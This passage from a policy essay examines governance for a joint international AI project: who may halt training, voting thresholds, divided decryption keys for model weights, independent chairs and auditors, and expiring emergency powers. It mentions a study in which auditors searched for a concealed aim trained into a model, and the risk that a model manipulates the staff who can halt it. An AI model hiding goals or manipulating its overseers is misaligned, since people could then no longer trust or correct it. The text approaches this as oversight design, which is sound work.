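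- A few people get exclusive use of models that are better than humans at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and build up power until nobody can stop them. Here the danger is uncontrolled internal use.

An AI model can refuse too, but whether it does depends on how its developer trained and configured it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. OpenAI's agents were running without some of the usual safeguards because the tests were supposed to measure their full abilities. A joint project would need to run such tests as well, so it would have versions of its models that refuse very little. Access to those versions needs the tightest control.

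Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the same worry about a board's control over a chief executive. If a company built the first AGI, its chief executive could "outwit or collude with the Board and largest shareholders", or start ignoring them. The paper argues that a company is less likely than a government project to end up dominating the world, because the company's own government can monitor it and take it over.

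A joint AI project would have no higher authority to check it. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips, but Forethought points out that a group of governments would have more military power than one government alone and might include the whole chip supply chain. The checks would therefore have to come mostly from the members. Forethought counts this as an advantage, since the other governments could oppose a member that became more authoritarian. They could do so only if they had their own means of stopping the project or seeing inside it, and a government that receives only the director's reports has neither.

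The argument depends on AI much more capable than today's, held by people far ahead of everyone else. If several projects have similar models, a plotter's opponents have equally capable help. Forethought's note is unfinished, and its author says nobody knows how fast or how concentrated progress will be. AI could also help the people keeping watch, for example by reading every instruction staff give the strongest models, which no team of human auditors could do.

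Security experts may object that involving more people in decisions gives spies more targets. That is a good reason to limit how many people can reach the weights, but a weaker reason to limit how many vote, because a board member can approve or refuse a use of the model without having a copy.

### One may stop, several must agree to start

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line. The person who halted the run would have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. If the threat still looked credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official a few hours later.

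Suppose nine people can halt a run. Each judges independently, notices a real danger half the time, and mistakenly sees one 5% of the time.

| Rule for halting | Chance that they halt a dangerous run | Chance that they halt a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the nine | 99.8% | 37% |
| A majority of the nine | 50% | 0.003% |

The first rule catches almost every danger but also stops more than a third of safe runs. Those halts are tolerable if they are short, since a day is about 1% of a three-month run, but not if each one lasts until a divided board can agree.

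Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that saboteurs could exploit a rule that lets everyone halt a run. She suggests staff could instead file requests that the audit or risk team would have to review quickly, but she thinks it more cautious to keep the rule and require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

Her plan is unclear about how a pause ends. Longer pauses need increasingly senior approval, so a pause seems to lapse unless someone extends it. But she also lists resuming training after a pause among the decisions that could need a supermajority. If restarting takes six votes out of nine, any four members can prolong a pause indefinitely, whoever ordered it. A member government with a secret project of its own, the case that worried Brundage, would need only three allies to keep the joint project paused.

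Making the restart rule depend on what the auditors find could close the gap. The board could restart the run by simple majority if the auditors find no fault, and by two-thirds if they find one or cannot tell. It would have to vote within a few days, and nobody could halt the run again on the same evidence. The auditors would have a lot of influence, so their independence would be more important.

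Hastings-Woodhouse would also have one person carry out every halt. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. But one person could be asleep or involved in a plot. In a joint project, two people from different member states could hold the post, and either could carry out a halt alone.

### Divided keys

Encryption can enforce a voting rule on the use of the weights, because nobody can use an encrypted file without the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

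Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A line starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The first person gets the line's height after one step (10), the second after two steps (13) and the third after three (16). Any two of these points determine the line, so two people can trace it back to 7. One person has only a single point, and a line through it could start anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few points reveal nothing about the key. To require six holders out of nine, they replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

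Divided keys, like other high thresholds, can lead to stalemate. If four of the nine keyholders lose or withhold their shares, the other five can't unlock anything. That may be acceptable for releasing the weights, but not if the project has to unlock its model to repair a fault or defend itself.

Dividing the decryption key among several people protects stored weights much better than weights in use, because the weights have to be decrypted before the model can run, and someone who controls the machines may then be able to copy them. A limit on how much data can leave the building helps protect weights in use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so sending out a full copy at a gigabyte a day would take nearly three years. Somebody has to maintain that limit, but the director should not be able to lift it alone.

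### A separate chair, and auditors who answer to the board

The IMF's managing director chairs the board that supervises her. A joint AI project could avoid this by having its board elect a chair who does not run the laboratory. The chair would call meetings, set the agenda and record the board's decisions, so the chief executive could not keep an awkward question off the agenda.

A separate chair could become the director's rival, as happened between the two heads of EADS, or the director's ally. If they collude, the chair controls the board's agenda while the director runs the laboratory, and the rest of the board may take a long time to notice. Giving ordinary members the rights over agendas and votes that the ECB's governors have would offer some protection. It would also help if the chair came from a different country than the director and could not later take a job in the project.

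The board also needs information that the chief executive has not filtered. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two teams, one that audits whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work, and one that only estimates how much risk the project creates. She separates the second team from the managers because people who weigh risks against benefits tend to bias their estimates of the risks. She notes that a 1983 US National Research Council report on hazards such as chemicals drew the same distinction but did not recommend separating the staff, for fear that they would stop talking to each other. She would rely on frequent joint meetings to prevent that.

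Staff who disagree with a safety decision could take it to a panel of three people outside their chain of command, as employees of the US nuclear regulator can. A representative could speak for them so that they remain anonymous. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had no such channel and relied on a secret memo.

Few people know both AI and auditing, so most auditors would come from the laboratories they inspect and might hope to go back. The board could reduce the risk of collusion by recruiting them from several countries and by requiring its own consent before anyone dismisses them. Auditors would also need full access to the model and its training data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which four teams looked for a concealed aim that had been trained into a model. The three teams with the weights and training data found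 it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The aim was not loyalty to a person, and a plotter might hide such a loyalty better, but the result suggests that auditors who can only question the finished model may miss a secret loyalty.

### Emergency powers that expire

Some emergencies call for more than a halt. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the records of the July attack and finished in hours what it says would usually have taken days. The director of a joint project might need the project's strongest model at short notice to defend its systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about this kind of use, because defending a network and attacking one take similar skills.

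The director could hold that power for a day or two, for defensive purposes the board had listed in advance, with auditors receiving a complete record as the work happened. Similarly, in MIRI's drafts, a Director-General's emergency orders lapse after 30 days.

The main objection to giving one director emergency powers is that emergencies tend to recur, and a director who gains from one has a reason to find another. Expiry dates on emergency orders work only if the director cannot renew them alone. Each renewal could require a larger majority than the last, so that orders become harder to extend. But one bloc could then end a justified order too early by refusing to renew it, so this rule suits powers to use models or change rules better than powers to order a halt.

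Forethought's note proposes making the whole arrangement explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years, as Intelsat's members did. By then, people would understand AI better and could use its help to design something permanent.

If the talks fail and the old rules continue, the members they favour have no reason to negotiate. If the project's authority lapses instead, somebody still has the data centres and the weights. Intelsat's members could safely take years to replace Comsat as manager, but whoever runs the AI models when the deadline arrives might have become much stronger than the other members.
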